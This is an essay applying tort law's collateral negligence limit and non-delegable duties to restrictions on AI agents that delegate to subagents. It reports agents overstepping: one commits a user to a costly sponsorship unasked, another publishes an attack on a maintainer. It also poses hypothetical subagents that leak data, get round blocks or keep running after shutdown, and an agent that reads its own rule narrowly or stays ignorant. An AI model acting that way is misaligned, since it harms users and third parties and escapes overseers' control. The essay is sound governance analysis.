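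Section 426 of the American Restatement seems to contradict the argument that the limit is redundant, because only its second condition is about the risks of the work. The first is that the negligence lay solely in how the contractor worked, and the third is that the principal had no reason to expect it. Neither would be necessary if the limit only restated a duty about those risks.

In practice, the first and third conditions add little when the duty comes from dangerous work. If the injury came from a normal danger of the work, the principal fails the second condition and loses the protection, however surprising the negligence was. The other two conditions can only narrow that protection.

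Failing to meet one of those conditions does not create a duty either. Suppose the acid firm knew that the haulier's driver often used his phone at the wheel. The firm could not rely on section 426, because it had reason to expect the negligence. But the cyclist would still have to show that the firm had broken some duty, and no acid had escaped. He would have a better claim in ordinary negligence, that the firm was careless to hire that haulier. If the firm knew of a special danger, such as the haulier's habit of carrying loose drums, its non-delegable duty under section 427 could be wider, but that would help the cyclist only if the drums injured him.

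Section 426 has a clearer effect of its own when the duty comes from control of a building. In *Broome v. Byrd*, the painter's drop cloth could make the vestibule unsafe, so the owner's duty covered the danger. Section 426 could still excuse the owner if a cloth there was neither a normal risk of the job nor something the owner had reason to expect. Without that limit, the woman who tripped would only have to prove that the painter was negligent.

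In that case, the limit does more than restate what the duty covers, but it is harder to justify. The court's reasons for making the owner responsible, such as the owner's ability to insure, apply as much to an unexpected cloth as to an expected one, so the owner cannot argue that those reasons no longer apply.

The owner can still rely on the argument about long jobs. An owner who had to pay for every careless act that briefly made a building unsafe would get little benefit from hiring an independent contractor. But the New Mexico court had already addressed much of that problem by confining the duty to areas the owner still controlled. An owner who had handed a closed-off building site to the contractor would not be liable under that duty for the contractor's carelessness there. The vestibule was different because people still had to walk through it to leave work, and a drop cloth was just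 as easy to trip over whether or not the owner had expected one there.

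## How far should a restriction on an AI system follow its subagents?

An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task over several steps, can delegate parts of the task to other AI processes, called subagents. Suppose a company has told its agent never to send customer data outside the company. That restriction would be almost useless if the agent could avoid it by delegating, so it must cover subagents to some extent. But subagents can also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with data leaving the company. Someone has to decide which mistakes break the restriction, much as a court decides which of a contractor's careless acts fall within a principal's duty.

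### How have writers applied contractor law to AI agents?

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares some AI agents to independent contractors. A user who sets a goal and leaves the agent to work out the steps controls the result but not the method, and courts look for the same division when deciding whether someone is a contractor.

One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

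Yao argued that the user in such a case should not automatically be liable for methods the agent chose. The developer, or whoever deployed the agent, may be liable instead for letting it make large financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Yao compared an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so large that the employer is not liable. The developer would then be liable for a defective product.

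The comparison with contractors is imperfect. An AI agent, unlike a roofing firm, cannot compensate the people it injures, so Yao has to put the developer in the contractor's place. The loss in Davos also fell mainly on the user, whereas the contractor cases involve injured strangers. Yao also notes that defendants in California can no longer rely on an AI system's autonomy by itself as a defence. A user there would need a better argument than that the agent chose its own methods.

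Other writers start from employment. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, accept that hiring a contractor does not create vicarious liability, but assume that people control their AI agents closely enough to be vicariously liable for them. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls vicarious liability "an awkward fit" because an employer may be unable to foresee or control what an AI system does.

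Gabison and Xian also thought a user would be more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision if the agent chose further agents for parts of its task. That claim is about the user's own carelessness, which the collateral negligence limit has never excused.

All these arguments concern the general rule about contractors or its counterpart for employees, but English lawyers have also considered the exception, the non-delegable duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, is a legal statement by a group of lawyers about harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the statement rules out vicarious liability for the acts of an AI system because the system is not a legal person. But an organisation can be liable if it owes a non-delegable duty.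 For example, a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool cannot avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide.

The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the discussion of non-delegable duties is new in the final version, and that the trust could seek a contribution from the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that the trust must choose appropriate tools and train its clinicians. But both concern the trust's own care, and a trust that did both well could still breach a non-delegable duty.

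The collateral negligence limit matters in the hospital example. If the tool misses a tumour, it has failed at the function the trust delegated to it. If it reads the scan correctly but leaks the patient's address, the trust could argue that the leak was collateral to diagnosis, although data protection law might still make the trust liable.

Neither Yao nor Mandagere mentions the limit, and searches found no work that applies collateral negligence to AI. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the tort cases, and no known authority supports it.

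### Two careless subagents

Suppose an AI system runs a company's online shop and has been told not to send customer data outside the company. The payment page starts to fail, and the system assigns two subagents to find the fault. The first posts an error log on a public programming help forum without checking the log, which contains customers' names and addresses. The second sorts one column of an order spreadsheet without the others, so every order now appears beside the wrong customer.

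The AI system is like the shopkeeper who hired a roofer, its subagents are like the roofer, and the restriction is like the non-delegable duty.

Several older definitions of collateral negligence would treat the two mistakes alike. Both subagents were doing their assigned jobs and were careless about a detail. Neither mistake would leave a trace on the repaired payment page, so Justice Wills would presumably have called both collateral.

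The mistakes differ in whether the harm came from the risk that the duty was meant to guard against. The company imposed the restriction because outsiders might get hold of customers' details. Posting the log let them do that, so it broke the restriction. Damaging the spreadsheet did not break it, because the spreadsheet never left the company.

The second subagent still did bad work. The company presumably wants accurate records as well as private ones, and an ordinary instruction to work carefully would cover the spreadsheet. Similarly, the roofer who knocks down a cyclist is liable for his driving even though the shopkeeper is not. The company should repair the spreadsheet and find out what went wrong, but it has no reason to tell its customers that their data has leaked.

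Now suppose nobody notices the sorting error, and the next morning the shop emails each customer the details of somebody else's order. The customers are outside the company, so the careless sorting has led to the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. Sorting a spreadsheet badly, like dropping a paint bucket, is therefore not collateral in itself. If the AI system discovers the error before the emails go out, the restriction requires it to stop them.

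### What does it cost to draw the line in the wrong place?

As in the tort cases, the result depends on how broadly one describes the risk. The table shows whether four events would break three versions of the restriction.

| What happens | "Do not email customer files to outsiders" | "Do not let customer data reach outsiders" | "Do not mishandle company data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent posts the log on a public website | No | Yes | Yes |
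| A subagent scrambles the spreadsheet | No | No | Yes |
| The shop emails customers each other's order details | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A subagent sends a software supplier an error code that contains no customer data | No | No | Arguable |

The first version is too narrow because it bans one method of sending data instead of banning leaks by any method. The company could add public websites to the ban after the first leak and shared folders after the second, but each addition would come too late for the customers whose details had already got out. The ban may not even cover the misdirected emails, since a system could treat order details in the body of an email as something other than a "file".

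The third version, under which every mistake with data breaks the restriction, has a less obvious drawback. The AI system can comply only by checking each edit, asking a person to approve it, or refusing to delegate. Refusing to delegate may not help, because the system could scramble the spreadsheet itself. Checking and asking both take time, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent's requests for clarification can burden the person it works for and undermine the value of delegating.

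A very broad restriction could also make a leak more likely. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests. An employee who has approved forty harmless spreadsheet edits in a morning may well approve the next request without noticing that it would post a log on a public website. The company would be safer if the system asked for confirmation only when data might leave the company.

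The middle version is better because it names the harm the company is worried about and leaves the method open, but it still needs interpretation. A subagent might put the log in an internal folder that an outside accountant can open, or replace the customers' names with numbers that somebody could trace back to them. The sensible way to settle such cases is to ask what the restriction was for, as the Alabama court did with the ordinance about sheds over sidewalks. The company was probably worried about a stranger who can work out the names from the numbers, but not about an accountant it already trusts with the same records.

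### Could permissions do the work instead?

A company can avoid some of these questions by limiting what a subagent can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each hand-over, so that a subagent receives only the permissions its task needs. An agent also cannot pass on authority it does not have. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a browser agent with permission to read one page should not thereby gain permission to submit forms.

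In the online shop, the first subagent needed to read the log but not to post on websites, and the second needed to read the spreadsheet but not to change it. Narrower permissions would have prevented both accidents, but only one of them broke the restriction. The fact that a precaution would have prevented a harm does not show that the rule was about that harm, as with the sidewalk shed that would have stopped the whitewash in *Drennen*.

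Permissions are probably the best protection against the leak, but they do not remove the need to interpret the restriction. Debugging often involves looking up an error message online, and a careless subagent could include a customer's name in the search. Permission to use a search engine would allow that search too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cryptographic methods can prevent further delegation from expanding a permission, but an AI model may have chosen the permission's scope to begin with. If the model chose badly, these methods will enforce the wrong scope.

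*Authorization Architectures* found that proposals for narrowing permissions reflect a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus. There is also no agreed way to describe a task's scope precisely enough for software to apply it and users to understand it. Courts have had much the same difficulty deciding what counts as "the work".

Another difficulty is deciding when a restriction should end. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents can keep running unnoticed after someone has shut down the agent that started them. In *Smith v. Lucky Stores*, the store's special duty ended when the crane set the letter down, because the court thought the danger had passed. A restriction on customer data should not end when the payment page works again, because the danger lasts as long as a subagent has a copy of the log, even if the agent that started it no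 longer exists.

### Compensation afterwards and conduct beforehand

The comparison with tort law is weaker because the two rules have different purposes. A court applies the collateral negligence limit after somebody has been hurt, to decide who pays, whereas a restriction governs what an AI system does before any harm occurs.

This contrast is easy to overstate. *Governing AI Agents* argues that legal duties aim to prevent an agent's wrongdoing as well as to "mop up" after it. Non-delegable duties are partly preventive. A shopkeeper who knows he will have to pay for injuries from falling slates has a reason to insist on a barrier.

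But a mistake about the limit is harder to remedy when an AI system makes it than when a court does. If a court wrongly calls the roofer's negligence collateral, the pedestrian loses one defendant but can still sue the roofer. If an AI system wrongly decides that a subagent's plan to post the log is collateral, the log goes onto the website. The subagent has no money to pay compensation, and compensation wouldn't make the addresses private again.

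In a tort case, each side describes the risk in the way that suits it, and a judge or jury with nothing to gain chooses between the descriptions. An AI system, by contrast, may have to interpret its own restriction while doing a job it has been told to finish. It is then both defendant and judge, and a narrow reading will usually be the quickest way to complete the task. The American Law Institute's Restatement of the law of agency, which *Governing AI Agents* quotes, requires a human agent to infer reasonably what the person giving the instructions wants. That is a better standard for an AI system than choosing the reading a defendant's lawyer would propose.

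Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, used agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, then looked to computer science for ways to do so. They thought that applying rules for human agents directly to software was not the best way to manage it. The collateral negligence limit should be treated similarly. Some parts of it describe what a duty covers, while others excuse a principal whom it would be unfair to hold liable. The first kind of rule matters much more for a restriction on an AI system.

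### Unusual methods

Courts have excused principals when a contractor did the job in a way nobody expected. In *McNamee v Hunt*, the contractor blasted out a hole instead of digging it, and it was fair to excuse the principal who had ordered the hole.

The same excuse would defeat the purpose of a restriction on an AI system. The company banned a result because it could not list every way data might leak. If the ban did not cover leaks by unusual methods, it would cover only the methods the company could have listed. *Governing AI Agents* warns that AI agents might take "highly unpredictable or unintuitive actions", and Yao describes a reported example. In February 2026 a software maintainer said that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly allowed it to find bugs, propose changes and blog, but had not reviewed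 the post.

A non-delegable duty for dangerous work also comes from the work itself, so a court has to ask which dangers belong to the job. That is why section 426 of the Restatement refers to risks "inherent in or normal to the work". A restriction on customer data, however, applies to every job. Suppose the AI system asks a subagent to choose a colour for the shop's logo, and the subagent uploads the customer database to a public website along with the design. Section 426 requires that the risk not be a normal one for the work, and the upload would easily meet that condition because choosing colours doesn't normally risk leaking customer data. But the upload still plainly breaks the restriction. The relevant risk is the one that led the company to impose the restriction, even if the job seemed unrelated to it.

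### The advantage of not looking

Section 426 also requires that the principal had no reason to contemplate the contractor's negligence when making the contract. If an AI system could use this excuse, it would be better off knowing less about what its subagents planned to do. Reading the first subagent's plan to ask for help on a public website would give the system reason to expect a leak, but it could claim it had no warning if it started the subagent without asking for a plan.

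A defender of section 426 could reply that it protects only principals who have not been negligent themselves, and that failing to ask for a plan may be negligent. That should prevent the worst abuses in tort cases, but it leaves open how much checking is reasonable, which is difficult to settle when an agent may start hundreds of subagents for small tasks. It also helps only after the leak, whereas a restriction should give the system a reason to read the plan while there is still time to change it.

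The recent liability papers mostly reject rules that reward ignorance. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer whose design prevents users from seeing what subagents do cannot escape liability by pointing to the user's failure to intervene, because that failure was a foreseeable result of the design. Yao would let courts count missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding responsible whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. It suggests that the company that provides an agent should be responsible for privacy breaches the agent causes and for anything the agent does outside its authorised scope.

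These proposals address which people or companies should pay damages, and none would make an AI system pay. Their reasoning still applies to restrictions, because the agent that starts a subagent is often the only one that can see the subagent's instructions and output as it works.

### Which parts of the limit survive?

The most useful part of the limit is its test of whether the harm came from the risk behind the duty. This test explains why the public log breaks the restriction and the scrambled spreadsheet does not, and it keeps a privacy rule from covering every kind of mistake. It is also easier to apply here than in many tort cases, because a judge has to work out a common-law duty from earlier decisions, whereas the company can write down the risk that concerns it before work begins.

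A restriction that names the forbidden result resembles the statute in *Hole v Sittingbourne Railway*, which required a bridge that opened. Lord Justice Lindley's definition of collateral negligence works well for such a restriction, though it is circular when nobody has settled what the principal's duty covers.

The conditions about unusual methods and the principal's expectations are relevant to how a developer should judge the AI system that delegated the work, but they should not decide whether a subagent has broken a restriction. Suppose the system removed customers' names from the log, passed on the restriction and blocked access to public websites, but the subagent recovered the names from a backup and got round the block. The restriction has still been broken, and the system has to report the leak and do what it can to contain it. But it delegated far more carefully than a system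 that hands over the raw log without warning, and a developer deciding whether to retrain it should take that into account. Similarly, in tort law a principal can breach a non-delegable duty without having been careless.

An AI system that is unsure whether a log contains customer data can wait until somebody has checked before posting it. Yao proposes that agents should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, such as those that are irreversible or affect third parties. Posting a log that may contain addresses fits both descriptions, while editing a spreadsheet fits neither if the company has a backup. If the system treated doubtful cases as within the restriction only when a mistake would be hard to undo, it would make fewer requests, and people might still read them. The collateral negligence cases offer no model for this, because judges classify a contractor's mistake only after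 it has caused harm.
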